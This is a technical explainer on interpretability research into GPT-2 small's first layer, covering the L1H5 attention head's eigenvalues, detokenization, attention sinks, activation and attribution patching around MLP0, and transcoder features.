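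A made-up example with two directions shows how this produces L1H5's behaviour. The first direction has eigenvalue 1 and represents being a colour. The second has eigenvalue −1 and distinguishes between colours. The coordinates are (3, 2) for " red", (3, 0) for " green", (3, −2) for " blue" and (0, 2) for " cat". The score of " red" is 9 − 4 = 5 with itself, 9 + 4 = 13 with " blue", 9 with " green" and −4 with " cat". So " red" scores higher with every colour than with " cat", but lower with itself than with the other two colours.

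This pattern can hold across the vocabulary only if some eigenvalues are negative. If none were, the score between two tokens could not exceed the larger of their self-scores, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The token with the highest self-score could then never score higher with another token than with itself.

The researchers computed 64 eigenvalues of L1H5's W_sym and found that 33 were negative. That count is weaker evidence than it may appear. Since each head works through 64 dimensions, W_QK is a product A Bᵀ, where A and B are both 768 by 64, and

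```
A Bᵀ + B Aᵀ = [A B] [0 I; I 0] [A B]ᵀ
```

The middle matrix has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. If the 128 columns of A and B are linearly independent, as they almost always are, the symmetric part also has 64 of each. Any head in GPT-2 small would therefore have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, including heads that attend strongly to copies. L1H5 must be unusual in how large its negative eigenvalues are and how strongly the token vectors point along their eigenvectors.

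### Rescaling the negative eigenvalues

The researchers tested their explanation by multiplying every negative eigenvalue by a factor α and recomputing the map of scores. In the made-up example, this changes the scores of " red" as follows:

| α | With " red" | With " green" | With " blue" | With " cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 9 | 13.4 | −4.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
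| −0.5 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The real map changed in a similar way. As α fell from 1.1 to 0 and then to −0.5, tokens scored higher with themselves, and related words continued to score highly with each other.

The first result follows from the algebra. Each negative eigenvalue is multiplied by a square in every token's self-score, so lowering α can only raise the score. The second result is more informative, because removing the negative directions could also have destroyed the categories. It suggests the positive directions hold much of the information about which words belong together.

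The test used only the map computed from the weights, so it doesn't show whether the edited matrix would make L1H5 attend to copies in real text, or how this would affect the model's predictions. L10H7's weights also gave a nearly perfect map, but its attention in real text did not fully match it. An analyst could replace L1H5's attention scores with the rescaled ones while GPT-2 runs on ordinary documents, then measure the head's attention to copies and the change in predictions.

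### What L1H5 implies for replacement

If L1H5 depends on W_E as well as MLP0's output, then MLP0's output does not replace W_E for every head, even though deleting W_E after the first block barely changes the average loss. L1H5 reads the residual stream right after the first block, whereas L10H7 reads it after nine more layers have added to it.

However, the ablations don't quite establish that L1H5 reads W_E directly. The embedding reaches the head both through the residual stream and through MLP0. Mean-ablating W_E at the start of the model affects both routes, so it would disrupt L1H5 even if the head used only MLP0's output. The intervention on the residual stream around MLP0 is more relevant, but it has the same weakness if it also changes what MLP0 receives. A cleaner test would let MLP0 run normally and then remove W_E only from the vector that L1H5 reads.

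The weights could also help to settle how much each vector contributes. Writing M for MLP0(W_E), the map splits into four parts:

```
E W_QK Eᵀ = M W_QK Mᵀ + M W_QK W_Eᵀ + W_E W_QK Mᵀ + W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ
```

*The Self-Hating Attention Head* reports only the combined map, so it doesn't show whether M W_QK Mᵀ alone has the low diagonal and the high scores within categories. If M W_QK Mᵀ has both, L1H5 doesn't need W_E either, but if the pattern depends on the other three parts, L1H5 is a clear exception to replacing W_E with M. The sum is therefore the safer table to start with for heads in the earliest layers.

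## What the first attention layer adds, and when the table misleads

The table MLP0(W_E) leaves out everything that attention 0 writes. A better table can restore the part of that output that depends only on the current token, but no table with one row per token can represent the part that depends on the surrounding text. L1H5 depends little on either part, at least on the shuffled word lists in *The Self-Hating Attention Head*. In ordinary text, attention 0 gives MLP0 information about neighbouring tokens, earlier copies of the current token and the general content of the passage.

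### Splitting attention scores into tokens and positions

Attention 0 is easier to analyse than any later attention layer because its input is only the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues use this fact to split each attention score into six terms. Let e_i be the embedding of the token at position i, p_i the position embedding, σ_i the LayerNorm denominator, and b the product of the head's query bias and key weights. The score with which position i attends to position j is

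```
score(i, j) = e_i W_QK e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)     current token and earlier token
            + p_i W_QK p_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)     current position and earlier position
            + p_i W_QK e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)     current position and earlier token
            + e_i W_QK p_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)     current token and earlier position
            + b e_jᵀ / σ_j                  earlier token alone
            + b p_jᵀ / σ_j                  earlier position alone
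```

The vectors are row vectors, and W_QK and b include the LayerNorm weights. The split omits only terms that are the same for every j, which cancel in the softmax.

Kamoda and colleagues removed the terms one at a time and measured how much each head's attention changed. The two terms that mix a token with a position had little effect, while the other four had more.

The position terms favour nearby tokens. In most heads, the last term rises almost linearly with j, so the most recent positions get the highest scores. The term that compares two positions oscillates, but is also high near the current position. After the softmax, the oscillations nearly disappear and attention falls mainly on the last few tokens.

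Kamoda and colleagues compared this prediction with real attention at position 500 in OpenWebText. L0H7 followed it closely, but L0H1 mostly attended to position 500 itself instead, because tokens affect that head's scores far more than positions do. Its token-to-token scores run from −47 to 127, while its position-to-position scores span only about 40.

### Fragments of words

The token-to-token term shows which earlier tokens a head favours for a given current token. Kamoda and colleagues ranked all 50,257 vocabulary tokens by this term for the second halves of words that GPT-2 splits in two. For "iens", the top token in L0H7 was " sap", which makes " sapiens", and the next was "Al", which makes "Aliens". For "yo", the top token was "Tok". The same head also links whole words that form a name or a fixed phrase. Its top token was " North" for " Korea", " Albert" for " Einstein" and " aluminum"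 for " chloride".

This is evidence of detokenization, the combining of neighbouring tokens into a representation of the word or phrase they spell. Kamoda and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent tokens in OpenWebText and measured how well each head's token-to-token scores identify the tokens that precede a given token. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. L0H7 had the highest average, 0.88, followed by L0H11 with 0.81 and L0H6 with 0.79. L0H1 had 0.40 and L0H5 had 0.29, which makes sense for heads that attend to copies of the current token, since a token rarely follows itself.

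A high average doesn't prove that a head joins fragments, however. L0H11 attends almost uniformly to all the preceding text, so it can't do much to connect a token with its neighbour. Common tokens may also inflate the measure. A word like " in" comes before many other tokens, so a head that scores it highly for every current token, as L0H7 does, will do well on counts of adjacent pairs. The measure ignores L0H7's bias term, which appears to reverse this preference. Kamoda and colleagues found that the bias term favours rare tokens, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between the term and token frequency. The individual examples are more convincing, because frequency can't explain why " sap" comes first for "iens".

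"Berkeley" without a leading space shows what this means for the table. GPT-2 splits it into "Ber" and "keley". Suppose that at "keley" a head in attention 0 gives 60 per cent of its attention to "Ber" and 40 per cent to "keley" itself. Leaving out the position vectors and biases, it writes

```
0.6 · n(W_E["Ber"]) W_OV + 0.4 · n(W_E["keley"]) W_OV
```

MLP0 then receives this vector together with the embedding of "keley". Now suppose that one of its neurons responds to the combination. It gets 1.2 from "keley" and 1.5 from "Ber", and has a bias of −2. In the text, its input is 0.7 and its output after GELU is 0.53. In the table, "Ber" is missing, so the input is −0.8 and the output is −0.17. The row for "keley" therefore lacks the neuron's contribution and even contains a little of its opposite. (All of these numbers are invented.)

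"keley" may still be one of the easier fragments. It rarely occurs except after "Ber", so MLP0 could have learned to represent Berkeley from "keley" alone. "iens" is harder because the same row has to cover both sapiens and aliens. McDougall and colleagues' observation that L10H7 attends to "keley" and suppresses " Berkeley" doesn't settle whether "keley" alone is enough. An analyst could check this by looking up the "keley" column of the effective OV circuit. If " Berkeley" is among the most suppressed tokens there, the fragment alone is enough.

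### Where the word comes together

The scores show which tokens attention 0 attends to, but not what MLP0 does with the result. Several studies suggest that much of the joining happens after the first block. If so, the row for a fragment could describe MLP0's output fairly well and still be a poor guide to a later head's input.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted whole layers from several families of models, including all four sizes of GPT-2. Deleting a middle layer did little damage, but deleting the first made the predictions highly uncertain. They concluded that the first layer is less a normal layer than "an extension of the embedding", and that the model joins neighbouring tokens immediately after it. In support of this, they found that early attention layers give more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later ones do. But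 deleting the first layer removes both attention 0 and MLP0, so this experiment can't show how much joining has already happened inside that layer.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for the completed word directly, mainly in Llama2-7B. They broke single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the embedding closest to the vector at the last piece was the original word's. The match became frequent from about layer 8 and peaked at over 80 per cent around layer 15. For words that the tokenizer itself splits, they inserted the last piece's vector into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the complete word 64 per cent of the time.

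Attention from a word's last fragment to the earlier one was high in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90 per cent. MLPs seem to supply the full word afterwards. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the MLP outputs that carried the full word, the share of words they could recover fell from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs changed little.

The vector at the last fragment may even lose information about the earlier fragments as the model combines them into a word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that the vectors at the ends of multi-token words and names "forget" the preceding tokens in early layers, whereas those at single-token words don't. A head in a later layer would then read one vector for the word at the final position, with only traces of the fragments.

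The most direct evidence about GPT-2 comes from its two largest versions. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) paired artificially split words that share a last fragment, one of which the model reassembles well and the other badly. In Llama2-7B, for example, " po" and "or" give a vector close to that of " poor", but " err" and "or" don't give one close to that of " error". They copied the residual stream at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the vector near the end of the model moved towards the successful word. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, copying it after layer 1 closed only 2.3 per cent of the gap, and copying did not close 80 per cent until layer 7.

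The 2.3 per cent suggests that the model still uses the first fragment after the first two blocks. Those blocks may already have moved some information, because later attention layers can still read the first fragment, which belongs to the wrong word, and undo the change made by the copying. Busigin and Pinter didn't test GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers instead of 36 or 48 and might stop using the first fragment sooner.

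When they split " advanced" into " advance" and "d", Llama2-7B failed to assemble the word and predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as though "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". A context-free row for "d" would probably describe the token better in this case than when the model assembles the word successfully.

### Copies of the same token

L0H1 and L0H5 attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, including the current position itself. L0H1's attention to these copies decays exponentially with distance. L0H5 spreads its attention fairly evenly over copies throughout the text, except for common tokens such as commas and " and", which it seems to treat as a group. L0H10 does something similar with about a quarter of its attention.

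What these heads write is surprisingly simple. Suppose token t occurs at positions i_1 to i_n, all beyond about the hundredth, and the head gives them weights w_1 to w_n that sum to one. Every copy has the same token embedding, so the output, without biases, is roughly

```
λ_t ( W_E[t] + w_1 W_pos[i_1] + … + w_n W_pos[i_n] ) W_OV
```

Here λ_t is the factor by which LayerNorm multiplies the sum of the token and position embeddings. The first part is a fixed linear function of the token, in effect a second token embedding. It is the same whether the token has occurred once or ten times, because when there is no earlier copy, the head attends to the current position, which has the same token embedding. The context changes only the second part, the average position of the copies.

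This second embedding helps explain how attention 0 can write large vectors without making MLP0's output depend much on context. Computing the table with each position attending only to itself restores this embedding. L0H1 and L0H5 already attend in nearly this way when a token has not appeared earlier in the context.

Some neurons in MLP0 use the average position to detect repeated tokens. L0H5's contribution to neuron 1168 falls almost linearly as the position increases. If a token occurs at positions 200 and 500, L0H5 averages the two positions when it reaches 500, so it contributes more to the neuron than it would if the token occurred only at 500.

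That alone would not be enough, since the neuron would get even more for a new token at position 100. The other heads and the position embedding cancel most of the slope. After the first 200 positions, the total positional contribution for a new token stays near −0.2. For a repeated token, the neuron gets about 1.0 more for every 100 tokens of average distance. In the example, the average distance is 150, counting the current position as zero, so the total would be about −0.2 + 1.5 = 1.3.

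Neuron 1168 therefore responds to terms that recur perhaps once a paragraph, but not to common words, whose copies are too close together. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* gives a simplified model of a related mechanism that GPT-2 appears to use to measure the distance between copies. Nobody seems to have established whether later layers use neuron 1168 or similar neurons. If they do, a table will miss the effect, because it gives the first and second mentions of a name the same row. This matters most in tasks like indirect object identification, where the answer depends on which name is repeated.

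### The subject of the text

Attention 0 also summarises the preceding passage. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies six heads whose attention to earlier tokens decays at the same rate, over about 50 tokens. *Positional kernels of attention heads* gives them as heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Because their attention decays in the same way, their outputs can be added together, and in simplified form the sum at position i is

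```
summary(i) ≈ Σ_j f(i − j) c[t_j]
```

where f is the shared decay and c[t] is a fixed vector for each token, which combines what the six heads write for it. The summary is close to a bag of tokens. It records which words have appeared recently, but very little about their order.

The softmax complicates this because each head divides its attention by a total that depends on the entire text. *Positional kernels of attention heads* takes typical values of that total from one calibration text and treats them as constants, which makes the summary linear. An analyst can then multiply the vectors c[t] by MLP0's input weights to see which words would switch a neuron on.

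With this method, *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports hundreds of neurons in GPT-2 small's first layer that respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text. Some were inactive on the calibration text, so they must have been found from the weights. Even 300 would be about a tenth of the layer. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' results on single-word neurons, which cover only a small part of the layer.

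So MLP0 may give the token " set" one vector in a report on a tennis match and another in a computer program, while the table has one row for both. It is still unclear how much the vectors differ. A neuron can respond to context yet contribute little to the layer's output, and no one appears to have measured how much of the output comes from context-sensitive neurons.

The effect is probably strongest for common words. Kamoda and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its embedding, so common tokens tend to have shorter embeddings. When the embedding is short, attention 0's output makes up a larger share of MLP0's input, as does the position vector. Part of this output is another copy of the token, which reduces the difference. A stronger effect on common words would fit Ethayarajh's results for function words.

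### The first position

The first position in a text behaves differently from the others because its position embedding is exceptionally large. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) found that position embeddings vary only moderately in length after the first 100.

Kamoda and colleagues explain how this size attracts attention in the first layer. Before normalisation, the positional score of the first position is negative, like those of other early positions. LayerNorm divides each score by the σ at that position, and σ is much larger at the first position. If the raw scores are all −30, and σ is 3 at the first position but 1 elsewhere, the first position's score becomes −10 while the others stay at −30. The first position therefore gets most of the attention in a short text. In a long text, nearby tokens can score higher, and some heads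 then give the first position little or no attention.

Many later heads also attend heavily to the first position, a pattern called an *attention sink*. Gurnee and colleagues reported that in GPT-2 medium the value vector at this position is 19.4 times shorter than average, so a head that attends to it writes very little. MLP0 helps to create the sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink to an interaction between a learned query bias, MLP0's transformation of the position embedding, and the structure of the key weights. Interventions on ordinary language, mathematics and code confirmed this.

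MLP0(W_E) leaves out the position embedding, which this mechanism depends on. The row for the beginning-of-sequence token won't attract attention as the real vector does, so a simulated head will attend to other tokens instead. If the prompt has no beginning-of-sequence token, the same problem affects the first word. The last of the 1,024 positions also has an unusual embedding, with very low variance, probably because GPT-2 never had to predict a 1,025th token and so the embedding received little training signal.

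### Diagnosing a bad row

When the table disagrees with a head's behaviour, comparing three inputs to the head can narrow down the cause. The analyst picks a token in a real sentence and separately gives the head the token's row from the table, MLP0's actual output at that position, and the full residual stream just before the head. Each vector should have length √768, so that a difference in scale doesn't look like a difference in content.

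If the row and MLP0's actual output give different results, the table is missing something from attention 0 or the position embedding. If those two agree but the full stream gives another result, the missing information comes from W_E, attention 0's own output or a later layer. Repeating the comparison with the same token in other sentences shows whether an error comes from context or from how the analyst built the row. If the error is the same in every sentence, the row is at fault and a richer table can fix it, but if the error changes between sentences, the analyst needs vectors from real text.

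| Where the table is likely to fail | How the failure shows | What to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| The last fragment of a split word, such as "iens" | The head responds to the whole word in real text, but the table shows the fragment or a mixture of words that end in it | The residual stream just before the head, on prompts that contain the word |
| The end of a name or fixed phrase, such as " Korea" | The head's response to the token changes with the preceding token | The residual stream just before the head, averaged separately for each preceding token |
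| A repeated token | The head treats the second occurrence differently from the first | The residual stream after the first block, on matched prompts with and without the repeat |
| Text on one subject or in one format | The table works on mixed text but not on, for example, computer code | MLP0's output averaged over contexts of that kind |
| Very common words | MLP0's actual outputs are scattered widely and their centre is far from the row | MLP0's output averaged over many contexts, or real prompts if the scatter affects the head |
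| The first position | The table predicts too little attention to the first position and too much to the rest | MLP0's exact output there, stored from one run of the model |
| Information that attention 0 copies from the current token | Rows are wrong by a similar amount in every sentence | A table in which the heads of attention 0 attend only to their own position |
| A late head that reads several layers, such as L10H7 | The table ranks tokens correctly but predicts the wrong attention weights, and MLP0's actual output does no better | The context-free residual state, or the real residual stream if that also fails |

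## Handling the first MLP in a circuit search

To trace a circuit, researchers often run a model on two prompts that differ in a few tokens, then copy a component's output from one run into the other. This technique, *activation patching*, measures how much of the difference between the model's two answers passes through that component. MLP0 scores highly in almost any such experiment.

The prompts "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17" differ at only one position, because GPT-2 splits 1732 into " 17" and "32". The change can reach later layers through the token embedding (W_E), attention 0's output or MLP0's output. If later layers mostly get the token's identity from MLP0, then copying MLP0's output at that position from the 1701 run into the 1732 run has nearly the same effect as typing 01 instead of 32. The same would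 be true of a task about names, colours or verb endings.

Suppose changing the token shifts the model's score by 4.0 and patching MLP0 alone shifts it by 3.6 (both numbers are invented). This is evidence for replacement, because MLP0's output accounts for most of the token's effect. But it doesn't show how the model compares years. It mainly confirms that the answer depends on the token the researcher changed, which they probably already knew.

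MLP0's effect is more informative at positions where both prompts have the same token. MLP0's output can differ there only if attention 0 has brought in information from an earlier position. In a sentence that mentions John twice, for example, a researcher could replace only the first "John" with another name and patch MLP0 at the second. An effect would be evidence that the first block passes on whether the name is a repeat.

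### Greater-than: starting after the first block

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts about wars and other events with a start year and an unfinished end year. Their score was the total probability of two-digit endings above the start year's minus the total probability of the rest. GPT-2 small scored 81.7 per cent.

The search used path patching, which changes what a component receives or sends along one chosen route and leaves its other routes unchanged. For example, path patching can replace MLP10's direct contribution to the logits with the output it would have if the start year were 1701, while MLP11 still receives MLP10's normal output. The search worked backwards from the logits at the last position and found that MLPs 8 to 11 do most of the comparison. Those MLPs get the start year from seven heads in layers 5 to 9, including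 L9H1.

When only the paths in this circuit carried the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was 72.7 per cent, or 89.5 per cent of the original score. When the inputs were swapped, the score was −36.6 per cent.

MLP0 is not in this circuit, although it must have processed "32". The search ran at the last position, where the token is " 17" in both prompts, and it stopped at the heads that fetch the year. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues separately examined how the vector at the year's position came to represent the year.

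There they patched the heads' value inputs at the year's position. The main sources were MLPs 0 to 3, along with L0H1, L0H3 and L0H5. MLP0 did not rely on any of the attention heads in layer 0, so they concluded that it depends mainly on the token embedding. The extended circuit scored 71.5 per cent, which is 98.3 per cent of the smaller circuit's score. It traces the behaviour back to the input tokens but adds little to the explanation of how GPT-2 compares two years.

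The result for MLP0 is weaker evidence of token dependence than it seems. The two sets of prompts differ only in the last two digits of the start year, so the information attention 0 moves from the earlier words is the same in both. Even if MLP0 used that information heavily, the patching would not detect it. The experiment does suggest that MLP0 doesn't need any single head in attention 0 to supply a second copy of the year.

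MLPs 1 to 3 also matter at the year's position, so several early MLPs together produce the vector for "32" that heads in layers 5 to 9 use. MLP0(W_E) would represent only part of that vector. Several early and middle MLPs similarly contributed to L10H7's keys.

### Sequence continuation: keeping MLP0 as a component

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, kept the early MLPs in their search. They gave GPT-2 small sequences of numerals, number words or months inside ordinary sentences, such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March." The score was the logit of the next item minus that of the last item in the prompt. They mean-ablated components over a reference set of prompts with random sequence items, such as "8 1 4" in place of "1 2 3".

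Removing any one of the other seven MLPs from the full model did not lower the score by more than 35 per cent on any task.

| MLP removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | −62.58% | −95.98% | −84.80% |
| MLP4 | −14.19% | −49.24% | −23.88% |
| MLP8 | −25.19% | −43.17% | −41.33% |
| MLP9 | −71.33% | −84.10% | −83.97% |
| MLP10 | −32.71% | −42.09% | −32.53% |

Lan and colleagues suggest that MLP0 may matter because it acts as a "further embedding" after the embedding layer. They did not test this separately, but it is the natural reading because their replacement prompts change the tokens that MLP0 encodes.

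MLP0 and MLP9 look about equally important to counting by these figures alone, but the logit lens also shows a role for MLP9 in moving to the next item. In 1,531 of 1,536 numeral prompts, the top prediction was the last item in the sequence at some point before MLP9 and changed to the next item at MLP9. The same change occurred in 1,495 of the month prompts and 1,396 of the number-word prompts. The only evidence about MLP0 is the size of the drop.

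Layer 0's attention heads also need checking, as an odd result for L0H1 shows. Removing L0H1 from the full model lowered the score by 91.90 per cent for number words, but by only 4.60 per cent for numerals and 29.89 per cent for months. Lan and colleagues think the head recognises the repeated phrases in their prompts. But L0H1 also writes a second copy of the current token's embedding, so it may be helping to encode the number word itself. Removing its output first from MLP0's input alone, then from the later layers' inputs alone, would help distinguish these explanations.

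### Choosing where the circuit begins

A researcher can fold MLP0 into the input, keep it as one component, or split it into smaller parts.

Folding the first MLP into the embedding gives the simplest circuit. The researcher starts from the residual stream after the first block, or from the effective embedding, and explains only what happens next. This works well for the greater-than task, where the interesting steps come much later. But if part of the behaviour happens inside the first block, as when L0H1 and L0H10 help to detect repeated names, the circuit would treat that part as a property of the input. One can check for this by patching only the output of attention 0, at positions where the token stays the same. If the model's answer hardly changes, folding in the first block loses little.

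Keeping MLP0 as a component makes the circuit complete from the tokens to the logits, but a reader may take its large effect as a sign that it does something particular to the task. Keeping MLP0 can also make unrelated circuits look alike. If two circuits have five components each and share only MLP0, they have one of nine distinct components in common, even though the tasks may share nothing except a dependence on certain words. Comparisons between circuits are more meaningful if they leave MLP0 out, or report the overlap with and without it.

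Splitting MLP0 can show which property of a token matters, such as being a surname or ending in a particular digit. But the split relies on an approximation of MLP0, and the resulting parts may not be the ones the model uses.

### Why gradient estimates can go wrong at MLP0

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and position. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from a gradient instead. For MLP0's output at one position, the estimate is

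```
estimated effect = (m_B − m_A) · ∂S/∂m
```

where m_A and m_B are the outputs for the two prompts, S is the score, and the researcher computes the gradient on the first prompt. This treats the rest of the model as a straight line between the two outputs. The approximation is good when the change is small. But MLP0's output can change almost completely when the token changes, and every later layer reads it through nonlinear steps.

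LayerNorm alone can cause a large error in a gradient-based estimate. Suppose MLP0's output has two coordinates and moves from (3, 1) to (1, 3), and that a later layer divides the vector by its length and reads the first coordinate. The value falls from 0.95 to 0.32, a change of −0.63, but the gradient at (3, 1) predicts a change of only −0.25. For the reverse move, the gradient at (1, 3) predicts a change of 0.76, while the actual change is 0.63. The estimate therefore depends on which prompt the researcher starts from.

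Attention adds another source of error. If a head gives 99 per cent of its attention to a token, the softmax is nearly flat and the gradient is small. Suppose the new token lowers that position's score by 6 after scaling. The gradient predicts a fall to 93 per cent, but the attention actually falls to about 20 per cent.

The estimate can also fail inside MLP0 if the researcher uses a gradient to trace the token embedding's effect through the layer. GELU is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs, so a neuron with such an input has almost no gradient. If the new token would activate that neuron, the estimate misses the change.

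These calculations show how the errors arise but don't measure their size in GPT-2 small. Checking MLP0 exactly takes little compute, since a 15-token prompt needs at most 15 extra runs, one for each position. Often only one token has changed, so fewer runs may be enough. A researcher can therefore use exact patching for MLP0 and gradients for the thousands of other components.

Even an accurate gradient describes only one prompt. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replaced each MLP with an approximation that is easier to analyze. They could then use the weights to compute connections that hold for every prompt.

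### Splitting MLP0 into features

A *transcoder* is a wide network that learns to imitate an MLP while using only a few of its units at a time. For an MLP with normalised input x, it computes

```
z     = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec
```

Training minimises

```
‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ ‖z‖₁
```

The first term penalizes differences between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the activations in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Because a transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input, it describes what the MLP does to that input, unlike a sparse autoencoder.

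Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 units for every dimension of the residual stream, or 24,576 for an MLP in GPT-2 small. They call each unit a *feature*. Each has an encoder vector f_enc, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector f_dec, which it adds to the output when active.

To find the tokens that activate an MLP0 feature, they take the dot product of its encoder vector with every token embedding:

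```
de-embedding = W_Eᵀ f_enc
```

Each of the 50,257 tokens gets one score. For one MLP0 feature, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames. Finding this pattern required only the weights, with no search for examples in text.

The score leaves out the feature's bias, the position embedding, attention 0 and LayerNorm's division by σ. Leaving out the division favours tokens with long embeddings. Using the normalised embeddings from the first step of building MLP0(W_E) would remove that advantage.

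Dunefsky and colleagues tested their method in nine blind case studies, in which they tried to work out what activated a feature in MLP8 without seeing the text that activated it. For one feature, they traced the inputs back to MLP0 features for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years, and guessed correctly that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. Of the nine guesses, five were right, two were mostly right and two were wrong.

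In most of these studies, the researchers avoided looking at which MLP0 features were active, because that would have revealed much of the prompt. They describe these features as mostly single-token. This is informal evidence that the features depend on the token, but it doesn't rule out that context also affects them. A feature that responds to " set" only in reports on tennis would still have " set" at the top of its de-embedding, because the de-embedding considers only the token.

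### From MLP0 through L9H1 to MLP10

Dunefsky and colleagues then returned to greater-than. They used 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17", one for each pair of digits, and selected the MLP10 features whose activation varied most across them. To measure how strongly MLP0 feature i feeds MLP10 feature j through L9H1, they calculated

```
c_ij = f_dec(0, i)ᵀ W_OVᵀ f_enc(10, j)
```

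with vectors written as columns. W_OV turns what the MLP0 feature writes into what L9H1 would add at the last position, and the dot product with f_enc(10, j) gives the effect on the MLP10 feature. In a real prompt, one also multiplies by the MLP0 feature's activation and the head's attention to that position, and allows for LayerNorm.

The MLP0 features with the strongest connections had two-digit numbers among their top de-embedding tokens, even when the researchers used only the weights. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the vocabulary has only 100 such tokens.

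They also calculated which start years activate each MLP10 feature, by adding up the de-embeddings of its ten most strongly connected MLP0 features:

```
score_j[t] = Σ_i c_ij (f_enc(0, i) · W_E[t])
```

The three MLP10 features that varied most each scored highest on the start years for which the feature raises later years and lowers earlier ones. So a few features, each covering a range of start years, seem to do much of the comparison. This fits Hanna and colleagues' finding that no single MLP10 neuron computes greater-than, but ten together already approximate it.

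The sum leaves out the ReLU, which can distort the scores. Suppose a number's de-embedding scores are 5 on one MLP0 feature and −8 on another, and their connections to the MLP10 feature are 2 and 1. The formula gives 10 − 8 = 2. In the transcoder, ignoring biases, the second feature would be inactive and the total would be 10. The effective embedding avoids this problem, because the GELU has already been applied to every row. With M[t] as a column, the corresponding score is

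```
f_enc(10, j) · W_OV M[t]
```

This method needs a transcoder for MLP10 but not for MLP0. It doesn't show which property of the token is responsible, so the two methods are useful together. If they rank the start years differently, the sum over MLP0 features is the first thing to check.

Replacing several MLPs with transcoders can also remove distinctions the model makes. One MLP8 feature responds to "caught" as a participle. Its activation was 19.97 for "He was caught" and 0.81 for "He caught the ball". When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, so most of the contrast disappeared. The experiment doesn't show which layer's transcoder caused this. Their method also treats attention weights as fixed, so it can't explain why L9H1 attends to the start year.

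Besides passing on the year, L9H1 often promotes the next number. In a test modelled on the copy score, Lan and colleagues found the next number among the head's top five outputs for 87.37 per cent of the numerals from 1 to 97. For "78", the top three were " 79", "80" and "81". For "August", they included "eighth" and "ninth". Some of the upward shift in greater-than may therefore begin in this head. The result for "August" suggests that the vector after the first block encodes the month's place in the year in a form L9H1 can turn into an ordinal.

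### Digits in MLP0's output

The best evidence for how MLP0 encodes an item's place in a sequence comes from Gould and colleagues' study of the successor head L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B. Pythia runs attention layer 0 and MLP0 in parallel, so MLP0 doesn't receive the attention layer's output, and its output for each token doesn't depend on the surrounding text.

Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on MLP0's outputs for sequence items, mostly numerals from 0 to 500. For each number, they removed one feature at a time and found which removal most reduced the next number's probability after L12H0 was applied. Numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93, tended to share their most important feature. On average, 58.5 per cent of the numbers in each group had the same one. They call these the *mod-10 features*, f₀ to f₉. Passing f₃ alone through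 the head and W_U, for example, raised the logits of numbers ending in 4.

A sparse autoencoder can find patterns that depend on its training, so they looked for the same features in two other ways. First, they trained a linear probe to predict a numeral's last digit from MLP0's output. The probe's ten directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the mod-10 features. On number words, ordinals, Roman numerals, months and days, none of which it had seen, the probe gave the right digit for 94 of 102 tokens, whereas guessing would get about ten right. Some of these tokens are the same word with and without a leading space, so the tests are not all independent.

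The eight failures were "January", "December", "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday", "V", "X" and "XV". Months show one limitation of counting by last digit, since January (1) and November (11) share a last digit, as do February (2) and December (12). Gould and colleagues found that f₁ behaves like November and f₂ like February.

Second, they removed individual MLP0 neurons and measured how much this lowered the probability of the next number. Among the 16 most important neurons, the most common pattern was a spike in activation at every tenth number. At least two neurons shared f₆, so the features don't correspond to single neurons.

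The researchers also tried to change a token's place in its sequence by editing its row. For example,

```
MLP0(W_E["fifth"]) − k f₅ + k f₇
```

should act like the row for "seventh", and the successor head did indeed turn it into "eighth". The constant k sets the size of the edit. They chose it by measuring how far the original row extends along the feature they remove, and doubled that amount for months. When the new digit was larger than the old one, the edit worked in between 53 per cent of cases, for months, and 89 per cent, for the numbers 20 to 29.

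Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed. Changing the 5 in "35" to a 3 should make the head predict 34, but the head gave high logits to 43 instead. The mod-10 features are too weak to overcome L12H0's bias toward later items. The edits also failed for days and letters.

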